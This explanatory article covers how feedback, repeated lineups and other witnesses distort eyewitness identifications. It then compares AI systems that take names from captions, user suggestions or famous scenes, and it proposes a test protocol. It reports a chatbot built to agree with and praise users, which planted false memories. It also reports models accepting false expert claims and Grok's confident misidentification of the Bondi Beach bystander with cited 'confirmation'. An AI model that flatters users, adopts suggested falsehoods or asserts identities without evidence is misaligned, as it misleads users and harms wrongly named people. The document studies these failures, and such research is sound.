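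Participants who had received praise remembered being more certain. They also remembered having a better view of the gunman, a clearer memory of him and a quicker decision, although the praise could not have changed any of these. The effect was just as large in people who denied that the feedback had influenced them. In a second experiment, some participants rated their certainty before hearing the feedback. This weakened the effect but did not remove it, so a witness who has already stated their confidence may still misremember it later.

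Other laboratories have found the same effect many times. *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined the results of 20 articles with about 7,000 participants. According to slides on the analysis presented to the National Academies, confirming feedback raised witnesses' ratings of their view by 0.58 standard deviations and of their attention by 0.48. The average witness who received confirming feedback rated their view higher than about 72% of witnesses who received no feedback. An earlier analysis, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), found a large effect on remembered certainty. The effects were smaller for more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view, and for feedback that the choice was wrong. Similarly, *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback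 and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) found that, among 253 mistaken witnesses, recalled confidence changed after confirming feedback but not after disconfirming feedback.

Courts have relied on witnesses' own reports of their certainty, view and attention to judge whether an identification is credible. One remark from a detective can inflate all three, so a witness's report of a good view and close attention may not be independent support for their confidence. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Oregon wrote that feedback has the "potential to increase the appearance of reliability without increasing reliability itself".

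Feedback has its greatest effect on witnesses who have little memory to go on. In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) showed 1,565 people a video of four football fans attacking a man. Each person then saw four six-person lineups, two of which included one of the attackers. After each decision, participants saw a randomly assigned message saying either that they had done very well and most people agreed, or that their answer was unexpected and most people disagreed. They then rated their confidence.

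To separate recognition from guessing, Bell and colleagues used a model in which a witness detects the culprit with probability *d*. A witness who fails to detect him may still choose him because his photograph stands out (probability *b*). Failing that, the witness may guess (probability *g*), and one guess in six falls on the suspect:

chance of choosing the culprit = *d* + (1 − *d*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g*/6].

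After negative feedback, the estimates were 0.30 for *d*, 0.06 for *b* and 0.54 for *g*. Together they predict that 40% of witnesses would choose the culprit, close to the 39% who did. On these estimates, about a quarter of the correct choices did not come from recognising him. The estimate of *d* was also 0.30 after positive feedback, as expected, since the feedback came after the choice.

Feedback affected confidence much more when the witness had guessed than when the choice was based on detection. High confidence (a rating above 70%) was 72% as common after negative feedback as after positive feedback among choices based on detection, but only 24% as common among guesses. The following table uses the raw counts, so it doesn't depend on the model.

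| | After negative feedback | After positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit chosen, any confidence | 618 | 623 |
| Innocent suspect chosen, any confidence | 197 | 220 |
| Culprit chosen, high confidence | 242 | 375 |
| Innocent suspect chosen, high confidence | 35 | 109 |
| Filler chosen, high confidence | 117 | 388 |
| Accuracy of high-confidence suspect choices | 87% | 77% |
| Accuracy of all high-confidence choices | 61% | 43% |

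After positive feedback, witnesses made about 1.5 times as many confident choices of the culprit as after negative feedback, but three times as many confident choices of an innocent suspect. Their confidence was also a much weaker indicator of accuracy. After negative feedback, suspect choices were 76% accurate overall and 87% accurate at high confidence. After positive feedback, they were 74% accurate overall and 77% accurate at high confidence.

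The experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from discouragement. Each participant also received both kinds of feedback, which may have increased the difference. The split between detection and guessing depends on the model's assumption that recognition is all or nothing. In signal detection theory, the same result would mean that feedback has more influence when the match signal is weak.

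### A second test of the same suspect

Police sometimes show a witness photographs and later hold a live lineup that includes the person the witness picked. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (Wixted, Wells and colleagues, 2021) explains why choosing the same person again doesn't confirm the first identification, though it can appear to.

During the first lineup, the witness compares each face with their memory of the culprit. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, making this comparison is a good way to memorise the faces. The suspect's face therefore produces a stronger match signal at the second lineup than at the first, even if he is innocent. The witness may attribute the face's familiarity to the crime rather than to the first lineup. A witness can make this source-monitoring error even after rejecting the first lineup.

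The Houston estimates can illustrate how much an earlier viewing could matter. Suppose one earlier viewing raises the average signal from an innocent suspect's face from 0 to 1 (an invented figure) and the thresholds stay the same. His face would then exceed the lowest threshold 39% of the time instead of 10%, and the high-confidence threshold 10% of the time instead of 1%.

A witness who sees the same man twice may find him familiar, but may also infer that the police suspect him, and may not want to seem inconsistent. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) cites a study in which 88% of people who had identified someone at a showup picked the same person from a later lineup, whether or not they had been right.

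Lin and colleagues tried to remove the suspect's advantage by showing the same six faces both times, so that all of them would be familiar. In two experiments with 1,474 people in total, participants were more likely to choose someone from the second lineup but no more likely to identify the culprit. Most people who had chosen someone from the first lineup made the same choice again:

| | Culprit in the lineup | Culprit absent |
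|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 75% | 66% |
| Experiment 2 | 68% | 67% |

By Bayes' rule, a second identification raises the odds of guilt only to the extent that witnesses repeat right choices more often than wrong ones. Dividing the first column of percentages by the second gives about 1.1 and 1.0, so a repeated choice would hardly change the odds. These ratios are only approximate, because the first column includes people who chose a filler twice. By comparison, a confident first choice of the suspect multiplied the odds by about 47 in the viewing-distance experiment.

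Repetition alone did not make these witnesses more confident. Among people who made the same choice twice, average confidence went from 56% to 57% in the first experiment and from 54.5% to 53% in the second. Confident choices of a suspect from the second lineup were still 83% to 93% accurate. Earlier studies in which only the suspect appeared twice had mixed results on whether confidence rises. The evidence that a second test distorts choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it inflates confidence. When confidence rises between tests, feedback is a likely cause.

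Repeating an innocent person's face across lineups can also make witnesses less likely to identify the culprit. Hinz and Pezdek, whose work Lin and colleagues review, had people look at a lineup without the culprit and later at one that included him. When the second lineup also contained an innocent person from the first, 42% identified the culprit, compared with 76% when all the other faces were new.

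Wixted and colleagues therefore want courts to follow the rule of testing a witness only once as well. Their main example is the case of Charles Don Flores, recounted in the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*. In 1998 a woman near Dallas saw two men enter a neighbour's house shortly before a murder. She described one of them as a white man with shoulder-length hair. The police showed her a lineup containing Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut, and she identified no one. At his trial the next year she confidently identified him, and the jury convicted him. On Wixted's reading, her evidence pointed towards innocence, because her description did not fit Flores and she had rejected him in the only test she took before his face was familiar to her.

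### Jennifer Thompson and Ronald Cotton

Jennifer Thompson's mistaken identification of Ronald Cotton involved both feedback and repeated testing. According to The American Prospect, she studied her attacker's face during the rape in July 1984 so she could identify him later, and helped the police make a composite sketch. A restaurant manager saw the sketch and named Cotton, one of his employees.

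The detectives showed Thompson six photographs and warned her that the rapist might not be among them. After several minutes she pointed to Cotton's picture and said, "Yeah. This is the one. I think this is the guy." One detective asked whether she thought that was him, and she replied, "It's him." Another asked whether she was sure, and she said, "Positive." When she asked whether she had done OK, a detective told her she had done great. She had gone from "I think" to "positive" before anyone praised her, but the detectives' questions may have sounded like requests for more certainty.

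Eleven days after the attack, she saw a live lineup of seven men. Cotton was the only one whose photograph had also been in the first set. She hesitated between two men before choosing him, and at first said only, "This looks the most like him." Inaccurate witnesses tend to use comparative language like this. A detective then told her that she had picked the same person as before. In *Jennifer Thompson*, a later Frontline interview, she said she was hugely relieved, because a court would have torn her apart if the two choices had differed.

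According to *The new science of eyewitness memory* (Gronlund and Benjamin, 2018), the jury at the trial heard that she was "absolutely sure" but did not hear her first answer. At a second trial in 1987, she saw Bobby Poole, the man who had actually raped her, and did not recognise him. The second victim of that night had picked a filler from the live lineup, but three years later she said she had recognised Cotton and had been too frightened to say so. In 1995, DNA from the second victim's case matched Poole, and he confessed to both rapes.

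In the Frontline interview, Thompson remembered being sure when she looked at the photograph. Her memory resembles the inflated recollections of Wells and Bradfield's participants, although she had said "positive" before the session ended.

Contamination can raise a witness's confidence without raising accuracy, so the police need to record the witness's first statement of confidence, word for word, before anyone responds to it. In Thompson's case, two short questions were enough to change how confident she said she was. A summary written at the end of the session could truthfully have said that she was positive. Asking her later how sure she had been would not have solved the problem, because feedback can also change a witness's memory of how sure they were.

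### Other witnesses and earlier photographs

Two witnesses who agree provide strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases* describes an experiment in which the two people in each pair watched different versions of a video of an electrician stealing from an empty house. The versions differed in eight details. The pair answered questions together, including some about four of those details, and then each person took a memory test alone. They were right about 79% of the differing details they hadn't discussed, but much less accurate about the ones they had.

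Other witnesses can influence confidence as well as memory. In 1994 Luus and Wells told people who had made a false identification what another witness had supposedly decided. Those told that the other witness had chosen the same person became more confident. This is particularly misleading in court, because two witnesses who are confident for this reason may seem to support each other.

Even a first lineup can be unreliable if the witness has already seen the suspect's photograph. Lin and colleagues describe a New York case in which detectives searched a database for black men of roughly the right height who had been arrested in certain precincts. A witness looked through the photographs and picked the 31st, which showed St. Clair Steward. The detectives then put Steward in a lineup, and the witness chose him again. He spent two months in jail before DNA evidence cleared him.

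Witnesses can also see a suspect's face in the news or on social media without the police knowing. A witness may then confidently choose the suspect from an otherwise fair lineup because they remember the face from a photograph rather than from the crime. Investigators therefore need to ask what the witness has already seen and record the answer with the first statement, although the witness may have forgotten where they saw the face.

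### AI systems that contaminate memory

An AI system can give a witness false information and then praise them for accepting it. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested this combination with 200 people, who watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a camera near where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

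One group answered the questions in an online form, another answered them for a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third answered them for a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had instructed the third group's chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it told them they were right, praised their attention and suggested that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. The table shows the share of the five false details that people in each group remembered as real.

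| Interview | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the difference between them is the best measure of what the model's comments added. It was about 10 percentage points immediately afterwards and 8 after a week. Participants who had talked to the language-model chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had no interview, but at first they were not significantly more confident than those who had used the form or the scripted chatbot. Confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups.

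False memories nearly doubled over the week in the group that had no interview, possibly because the first memory test had introduced some of the false details. The increase reduced the gap between that group and the language-model group from about 26 points to 16. The experiment also had no human interviewer for comparison, and a person who asked the same leading questions and gave the same praise might have done as much harm. It therefore shows the danger of a chatbot that agrees with everything, but not that AI interviewers are generally worse than people.

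Pictures can also distort memory. In a later experiment, several of the same researchers showed 200 people a set of images, followed by either the same images again or versions that AI had changed. People who saw AI-generated videos made from edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again, and were about 1.2 times as confident in them. The researchers also followed up the chatbot experiment with 180 people who had read articles. Discussing an article with a chatbot that introduced false details caused more false recollections than reading a summary with false details. This supports the earlier result but doesn't exactly replicate it, because the material was text and the chatbot had a different role.

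None of these three experiments asked people to identify a face, so they don't show how often a witness would come to recognise an innocent person because a chatbot had named him or an edited video had put his face at the scene. The risk is plausible, since both would make a particular face familiar and suggest that it belonged to the culprit. An AI assistant that tells a witness they have picked the right person also gives the kind of feedback that Wells and Bradfield tested, so investigators should take the witness's first statement before the witness discusses the case with an assistant.

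## How captions, suggestions and familiar scenes change the name a model gives

AI systems that name people are also open to contamination. They can take a name from a caption, something the user says, posts in search results, or memory of a famous picture.

Captions on news photographs are usually right, so a model that repeats them will usually be right too. But someone who reads the caption and then asks the model may think two sources agree when the model has only repeated the caption.

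### A famous photograph with a different face

Bao and colleagues used 132 well-known photographs from Mandela-Bench, a collection they released in September 2026, to test models' memory for pictures. In each photograph they replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one and left nearly everything else unchanged. They used face recognition software to confirm that the new face did not resemble the old one, and also checked the pictures by eye. Giving the public figure's name was therefore an error, because that person was no longer in the photograph.

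The researchers asked 36 models who was in each picture and told them to say so if they could not identify someone. Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, named the erased person in 72.7% of its answers, the highest rate. Six models did so at least half the time.

The models also had to judge whether each photograph was real or fake, a question that did not ask for names. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash still mentioned the erased person in 74.2% of its answers. In more than half of those answers it called the picture fake, so the mention was not necessarily a mistake. In 32.6% of all its answers, it named the person and called the picture real. Half of the 36 models made that double error on at least a quarter of the photographs.

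Bao and colleagues tested whether five models could distinguish the original faces from the replacements. For each of 119 photographs, they showed the two faces separately on a plain background and asked, "Is this [name]?" A model passed if it answered yes for the original and no for the replacement. The last two columns of the table cover only the photographs on which the model passed, and are based on its answers when asked whether the whole picture was real.

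| Model | Named the erased person when asked who was shown | Pairs of faces told apart (of 119) | Whole picture judged real | Erased person mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68% | 81 | 30% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 62% | 55 | 64% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 50 | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43% | 47 | 70% | 30% |

Kimi-K3 could tell from the face alone that 55 of the replacements were not the public figure. It still judged 35 of those 55 photographs real when it saw the whole image, and mentioned the original person in 17 of them. The new face was evidence against that name, so the name must have come from the rest of the picture, which included the clothes, pose, setting and other people.

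One of the photographs is the 1948 picture of President Truman holding up a newspaper that had wrongly announced his defeat. Kimi-K3's answers about who was in the edited version changed with the question and with how much of the scene it could see. Shown the face alone, it said this was not Truman. Asked who was in the whole picture, it named Truman as the central figure. Asked whether the picture was real, it said that the photograph was genuine and that the man was not Truman but probably a broadcaster posing with the famous edition.

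Bao and colleagues have some evidence that a model doesn't miss a changed face in a full photograph simply because the face is smaller than in a close-up. When they put another celebrity's face into the same photographs, Kimi-K3 detected 70.5% of the edits, compared with 30.3% for synthetic faces. It could evidently see many of the faces in the whole picture, at least when it knew whose they were. The celebrity edits also altered more of the surrounding picture, but the difference in detection remained after the researchers allowed for that.

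The fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, answered no for 112 of the 119 genuine faces, which Bao and colleagues treat as a refusal to identify people. Yet when it was given the whole photographs and had to name the people in them, it named the erased person 38.6% of the time. A rule against identifying faces may therefore do little to stop a model from naming people by their surroundings.

In another part of the study, all 36 models named a scene's main figures less often when they saw only a crop from the edge of the picture. Kimi-K3's rate fell from 84.5% to 18.1%. This is weaker evidence, since a crop can leave out the main figures.

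These rates apply to near-copies of famous photographs, and an ordinary snapshot of a stranger would probably produce far fewer such errors. A milder form of the error may still occur when a stranger appears in a setting that a model associates with somebody. *Addressing the ID-Matching Challenge in Long Video Captioning* (2025) reports that descriptions of people's actions and surroundings can lead a model to misidentify them. The researchers chose 100 photographs of ten well-known people so that different people shared an action or a setting and each person appeared in varied ones. They then asked GPT-4o to judge from written descriptions whether two photographs showed the same person. A tester could use a similar set to check whether the name a model gives depends on the person or the setting.

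### Captions

Bao and colleagues also tested captions, though they measured how well models detected forgeries rather than which names the models gave. They used 145 photographs with a public figure added away from the centre. In one, George Orwell, who died in 1950, stands among the photographers at the 1986 World Cup final. A caption that correctly gave the event and date should have helped, because it supplied half the information needed to spot the contradiction.

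The true caption lowered the detection rate for 15 of the 21 models that usually recognised the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries. The drop was significant for six, and no model's rate rose significantly. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, fell from 77% to 53%. When the researchers cropped away the familiar scene and kept the same caption, all 21 models identified what was wrong with the picture more often. One plausible explanation is that a caption matching the remembered scene makes a model less likely to examine the people in it.

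Only Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 took the test with wrong captions, which named a different event from the same era. Both then called more than 90% of the forgeries fake, but they also called 81% and 84% of the genuine photographs fake, compared with about 15% without a caption. They were therefore calling most images fake, whether genuine or not. Both models also adopted the event in the wrong caption in more than 80% of their answers, and they explicitly disputed it in only 30% and 11%.

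Names may not change at the same rates. But a caption that gets the event right and the person wrong may be especially risky, because most of it matches the picture.

A model can only resist a misleading caption if it keeps track of which information came from the caption and which from the image. This resembles source monitoring in witnesses, and Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, took their term from that research. They gave 11 open models pictures with captions that described something entirely different, and asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. They took the answers that clearly described one or the other, and subtracted the share that used the wrong source from the share that used the right one. If a model uses the right source with probability *p*, its score is

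*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and 0.8 means one answer in ten comes from the wrong source. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were nearly perfect. Many smaller models were much less reliable, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero, which means its answers came from the wrong source more often than the right one.

Models with special markers in their input to show where an image begins and ends generally did better. When Hua and colleagues removed or swapped the image and caption markers in three of the best models, the models could still report what was in the image, but their accuracy on the caption fell to around chance. One reason may be that a caption is surrounded by other text, so without a label it looks like part of the question. Developers who feed search results or captions to a model should therefore label them clearly.

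A perfect score on this test does not guarantee a sound identification. The test's captions were unrelated to the pictures, whereas a false name may appear in an otherwise accurate caption. The researchers also told the models which source to use, while a user who asks "Who is this?" gives no such instruction.

### Names and claims from the user

Users often suggest an identity in the question, as in "Is this the man who robbed the shop?" The best evidence on how models respond to false claims concerns actions and objects. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) paired 186 videos of everyday activities with plausible false statements, for example that a glass object was wooden. In the prompt, the user claimed to be a video expert who had observed this and asked whether it was true.

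| | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| People | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 25.5% |

Ten of the 11 models scored below the 50% expected from random answers. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make it more likely to accept false claims. The original version of Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of them and the instruction-trained version rejected 29.1%, and a smaller pair of models showed a similar gap. In the Qwen models that the researchers examined internally, confident claims made the output probabilities nearly the same for a real video as for random noise.

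The score counts only false claims, so a model that says yes to every question would also do badly, and the score doesn't show how much of the agreement came from the user's supposed expertise. It does set an upper limit on how much a model's agreement can raise the odds that a claim is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 21.1% of the false claims, so even if it accepted every true one, its agreement would multiply those odds by only 4.7. The limit is 1.7 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 9.6 for the people in the study.

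These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones resist at least one kind of suggestion well. Bao and colleagues showed models genuine famous pictures and told them, "This looks AI-generated to me". Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 still called more than 99% of the pictures real. The older Gemma-3-12B called 83% of them real when asked neutrally and only 10% after the suggestion. The stronger models' memory of the pictures helped them answer correctly, but they would have no such help with a stranger's face.

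For faces, the closest evidence is Sony and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o accepted another system's mistakes when asked to explain that system's verdicts. The wording of the request strongly encouraged agreement, much as a user does by writing "I'm sure this is my neighbour, can you confirm?"

### Posts and sequences of pictures

An assistant that searches social media may find several posts about the same event that are each accurate but misleading together. For example, if no one posts the evacuation in between, a photograph of residents waiting for help followed by one of a rescue boat leaving suggests that the crew abandoned them.

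Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VisualMontage*, built 544 cases like this from 61 videos. For each case, a team of AI agents chose genuine frames, put them in a misleading order and added accurate captions. The researchers showed the posts to 12 models, which judged whether a particular false claim was true and stated their confidence. The table shows averages for six proprietary and six open models.

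| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted with no pictures | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| False claim accepted with frames from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| False claim accepted with the misleading posts | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| Average confidence in those last acceptances | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Another model checked whether the pictures and captions were faithful and passed 93% of the sets of posts. The models still accepted the false claim in 57% and 63% of all cases when only the sets that passed are counted.

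In a smaller comparison with one model and 38 cases, pictures alone misled the model 72% of the time, pictures with captions 64% and captions alone 42%, so the captions were not the main problem. Accurate captions may have helped by clarifying what each picture showed.

Asking the models repeatedly gave little protection against misleading posts. Hu and colleagues took the majority verdict from five answers by each model, and it was wrong about as often as a single answer. All five answers were based on the same posts, so their agreement did not add independent evidence. Estimating confidence by counting how often a model repeats a name has the same problem. If the input includes a false post every time, the model may repeat the false name every time.

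A second model acting as a judge did better, but it still accepted between 35% and 77% of the false claims, depending on the pair of models. In one group of cases, the researchers gave the judge the first model's confidence and reasons as well as its verdict. The judge then accepted slightly fewer false claims, but the share it accepted with high confidence rose from 31% to 68%. Human witnesses also become more confident when they hear that another witness agrees with them.

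All the claims in this study were about events. A model might similarly connect a picture of a man near a crime with a separate post about a named suspect, but finding out how often this happens would require an experiment with names.

### The Bondi Beach case

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach and killed 15 people. Video showed a man in a white T-shirt wrestling a gun from one of them. The man who took the gun was Ahmed al Ahmed, whom the German broadcaster DW describes as a 43-year-old fruit shop owner originally from Syria.

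The same day, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, misidentified al Ahmed as a former Israeli hostage. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* (2025) quotes Grok's post as saying "the man in the image is Guy Gilboa-Dalal, confirmed by his family". The post also cites the Times of Israel and CNN as confirmation, and describes the hostage's abduction and release. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025), the picture showed al Ahmed injured.

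The wording sounds certain but mentions no detail of the man's face. Real news reports about the hostage may well exist, but they could only confirm that he had been a hostage, not that he was the man in this picture. A reader who recognised the names of the news organisations could easily miss the difference.

The error itself is well documented, but its cause is not. Each of the explanations below is a guess.

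| Possible cause | What points to it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The user suggested the name | Grok's post begins with "Yes" | The user's question |
| Grok took the name from posts or news reports | It cites two news organisations | A record of what it searched for and found |
| The picture resembled pictures of the hostage | Nothing direct | Any sign that Grok compared faces |
| Grok was malfunctioning generally | It made many unrelated errors that day | An explanation from xAI, its developer |

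Gizmodo reports that Grok also answered a question about the technology company Oracle with a summary of the shooting, and described the video of al Ahmed and the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. A fault that mixed up users' questions or search results could have produced the hostage's name without any of the kinds of contamination tested above. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that xAI responded to a request for comment only with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

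Grok gave the bystander a second false name, Edward Crabtree, and there is much better evidence that text contaminated this answer. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* traces the name to an article that claimed to be an exclusive interview with Crabtree in hospital, on a website that showed signs of being AI-generated. DW found that someone had registered the site in Iceland hours after the attack. Posts with the name then spread on X, and Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found one with more than 2,000 reposts. Grok repeated the name when users asked who the man was, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1307* records that it reportedly cited the fake article.

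Crabtree does not exist, so Grok can't have learned his appearance from photographs. It almost certainly got the name from text published after the attack. The public record doesn't show whether that text was the article itself, posts that repeated it or a user's question.

Grok's answers about al Ahmed gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected it, according to Information Age's *grok lies about bondi beach shooting*. AFP describes a similar case, in which Grok mistook a video of the attack for cyclone footage and backed down when a user pressed it. These users were right, but a model that changes its answer under pressure may do so just as readily when the user is wrong. A change of answer after a challenge is therefore poor evidence that the new answer is correct.

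### Testing for contamination

A tester can measure contamination by showing a model the same picture under four conditions, asking the same question in a new session each time.

| Text with the picture | What to measure |
|---|---|
| None | The name and confidence the model gives from the image alone |
| The true name | How often it accepts a right name, and how far its confidence rises |
| A false name | How often it drops its own answer and adopts the false name |
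| Irrelevant text | Whether any text at all changes the answer |

The false name should belong to someone who could plausibly be the person shown, for the same reason that lineup fillers should be plausible. The irrelevant text should be about as long as the other texts. A photographer's credit works well because it contains a name that plainly isn't the subject's. The tester should remove names from the file name and the picture itself, or the condition without text will still contain some. Each condition needs several runs because a model's answer can change by chance.

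The basic measure of how suggested names affect a model is how often it gives the false name when the text suggests it, minus how often it gives that name without text. Each picture is tested both ways, so fairly small sets can be informative. If the false text changes 12 names from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

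Comparing the true-name and false-name conditions shows how much a model's agreement should raise confidence in a caption. If 80% of the captions a system receives are right, the odds that a given name is right are 4 to 1. When a model that agrees with 95% of true names and 60% of false ones accepts a name, those odds are multiplied by about 1.6, and the probability that the name is right rises only to 86%. A model that agrees with 95% of true names and 5% of false ones would get the same score in a test with only true captions, but its agreement would raise the probability to 99%.

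In Bao and colleagues' tests of faces shown alone, which included 40 recognisable faces, Kimi-K3 answered yes to 87.5% of the right names for those faces and 10% of the wrong ones. A yes therefore multiplied the odds that a name was right by nearly nine. This is only a rough guide to what a model can achieve, because the sample was small and the wrong names matched the people shown only in gender.

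Answers about people whose pictures have never been public need different scoring. A model cannot tell whether "Anna Berg" is the right name for such a person, so any name it gives comes from the text, and it should accept true and false names equally often. It can still usefully report that the caption identifies the woman as Anna Berg, so testers should count names the model attributes to the text separately from names it gives as its own identification.

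Text can change a model's confidence without changing the name it gives, so for pictures where the name stays the same, the tester can compare the model's confidence with and without text. When the model adopts a false name from the text, the tester can compare its confidence in that name with its confidence in names it got right without text. If the two are equally high, users can't tell from the confidence that the name is wrong. With an open model, the tester can also read the probabilities of the true and false names in every condition. A false caption might lower the right name's probability from 90% to 55%, which would leave the answer unchanged but make it much easier to overturn.

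The text should appear as a caption, as a claim by the user and as a search result, since a real system might receive it in any of these forms. A model might disregard the text in a stranger's post but still accept it from its user.

These texts won't reveal when a name comes from memory of a famous picture, because the model can use that memory in all four conditions. The tester can check for this by repeating the test with only the face visible. If the model names someone from the whole photograph but rejects that name when shown a clear picture of the face alone, the name probably came from the scene.

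### Restarting a model

No witness could take this test, because nobody can restore the memory a witness had before hearing a name or seeing a suspect's photograph. Jennifer Thompson, for example, could not look at the photographs again as if for the first time. The experiments on misinformation and feedback therefore compared different groups of people. They can show that praise raises confidence on average, but not how confident a particular witness would have been without it.

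A tester can compare a model's answers to the same picture with and without a false name, because a new session keeps no trace of the earlier conversation. An investigator who suspects that a caption influenced a real identification can run the picture again without the caption, if the same version of the model is still available. It is also easier to withhold text initially from a model than from a witness, who may have seen the news before the police arrive.

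A restart removes only what was in the conversation. Some assistants save notes about a user and bring them into later sessions, and a new search can return the same false post. Two chatbots that read that post are no more independent than two witnesses who have discussed the crime. A restart also does not change the model's training, so Kimi-K2.6 will still associate the same names with the same famous photographs. If enough websites repeat a false name, it may enter the training data of later models, and then a restart will not remove it.

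## Blind procedures for witnesses and for models

Withholding captions from a model until it has answered is similar to using a double-blind lineup, which psychologists have urged police to do since the late 1980s. In a double-blind lineup, neither the witness nor the officer running it knows which face is the suspect's, so the officer can't reveal it to the witness.

### The nine recommendations

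Double-blind lineups are one of nine recommendations that the American Psychology-Law Society published in 2020. Gary Wells and five other eyewitness researchers wrote them. Newswise reported that four of the recommendations updated advice from 1998 and five were new.

| Recommendation | First made | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interview the witness soon after the crime, on video | 2020 | It preserves the witness's description, and their account of the view, before later information can change them |
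| Write down the evidence against a suspect before holding a lineup | 2020 | Fewer innocent people end up in lineups |
| Use an administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is | 1998 | The administrator can't steer the choice or confirm it |
| Include one suspect, among fillers who don't make the suspect stand out | 1998 | A witness who guesses will usually pick a filler |
| Warn the witness that the culprit may not be there | 1998 | Fewer witnesses choose someone just because they expect the culprit to be present |
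| Ask for a confidence statement immediately | 1998 | Feedback can inflate confidence later |
| Record the whole procedure on video | 2020 | Written reports may be incomplete or wrong |
| Don't test a witness on the same suspect twice | 2020 | The first test makes the suspect's face familiar |
| Avoid showups when a lineup is possible | 2020 | A showup has no fillers to reveal a guess |

The 2020 version also extended the confidence statement to witnesses who don't identify the suspect.

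Requiring evidence beforehand raises the base rate of guilty suspects, so the same identification is more likely to be right. The warning makes witnesses more cautious but doesn't improve their memory. *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 analysis by Clark and others, which combined earlier studies and found that the warning made witnesses less likely to pick anyone but didn't help them tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. The warning can still be worthwhile if convicting an innocent person is worse than missing a guilty one.

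The advice on showups is the most disputed. Amendola and colleagues argue that researchers have assumed showups are suggestive without studying real ones, and that the patrol officer who runs one often knows little beyond the culprit's description. They cite an experiment by Key and others in which the fastest and most confident witnesses were equally accurate in showups and fair lineups, but less accurate in biased lineups. A hasty, badly assembled lineup may therefore be worse than a careful showup. But two thirds of the agencies that Amendola and colleagues surveyed allow the suspect to be in handcuffs during a showup, which does not seem careful.

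### How an administrator gives the suspect away

An officer who knows which photo shows the suspect can influence the witness without pointing to it. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, gives the example of an officer who says, "Make sure you look at all the photos," when the witness mentions a filler's number. If the witness hesitates between two faces, the officer may ask what looks familiar about the suspect's. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, which summarises a 2017 review by Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, adds the examples of smiling or leaning forward as the witness lingers on the suspect's photo. According to Kovera in *Eyewitness Identification*, neither the officer nor the witness seems to be aware of the influence.

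Greathouse and Kovera (2008), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, had 234 pairs of people play witness and administrator. They varied whether the administrator knew who the suspect was, whether the culprit was in the lineup, whether the witness saw the photographs together or one at a time, and whether the instructions were biased towards making a choice. Administrators who knew who the suspect was behaved in more biasing ways. Their knowledge had the greatest effect when witnesses saw all the photographs together after biased instructions, and in that condition it led witnesses to identify the suspect more often. With biased instructions, it also led them to choose fillers less often.

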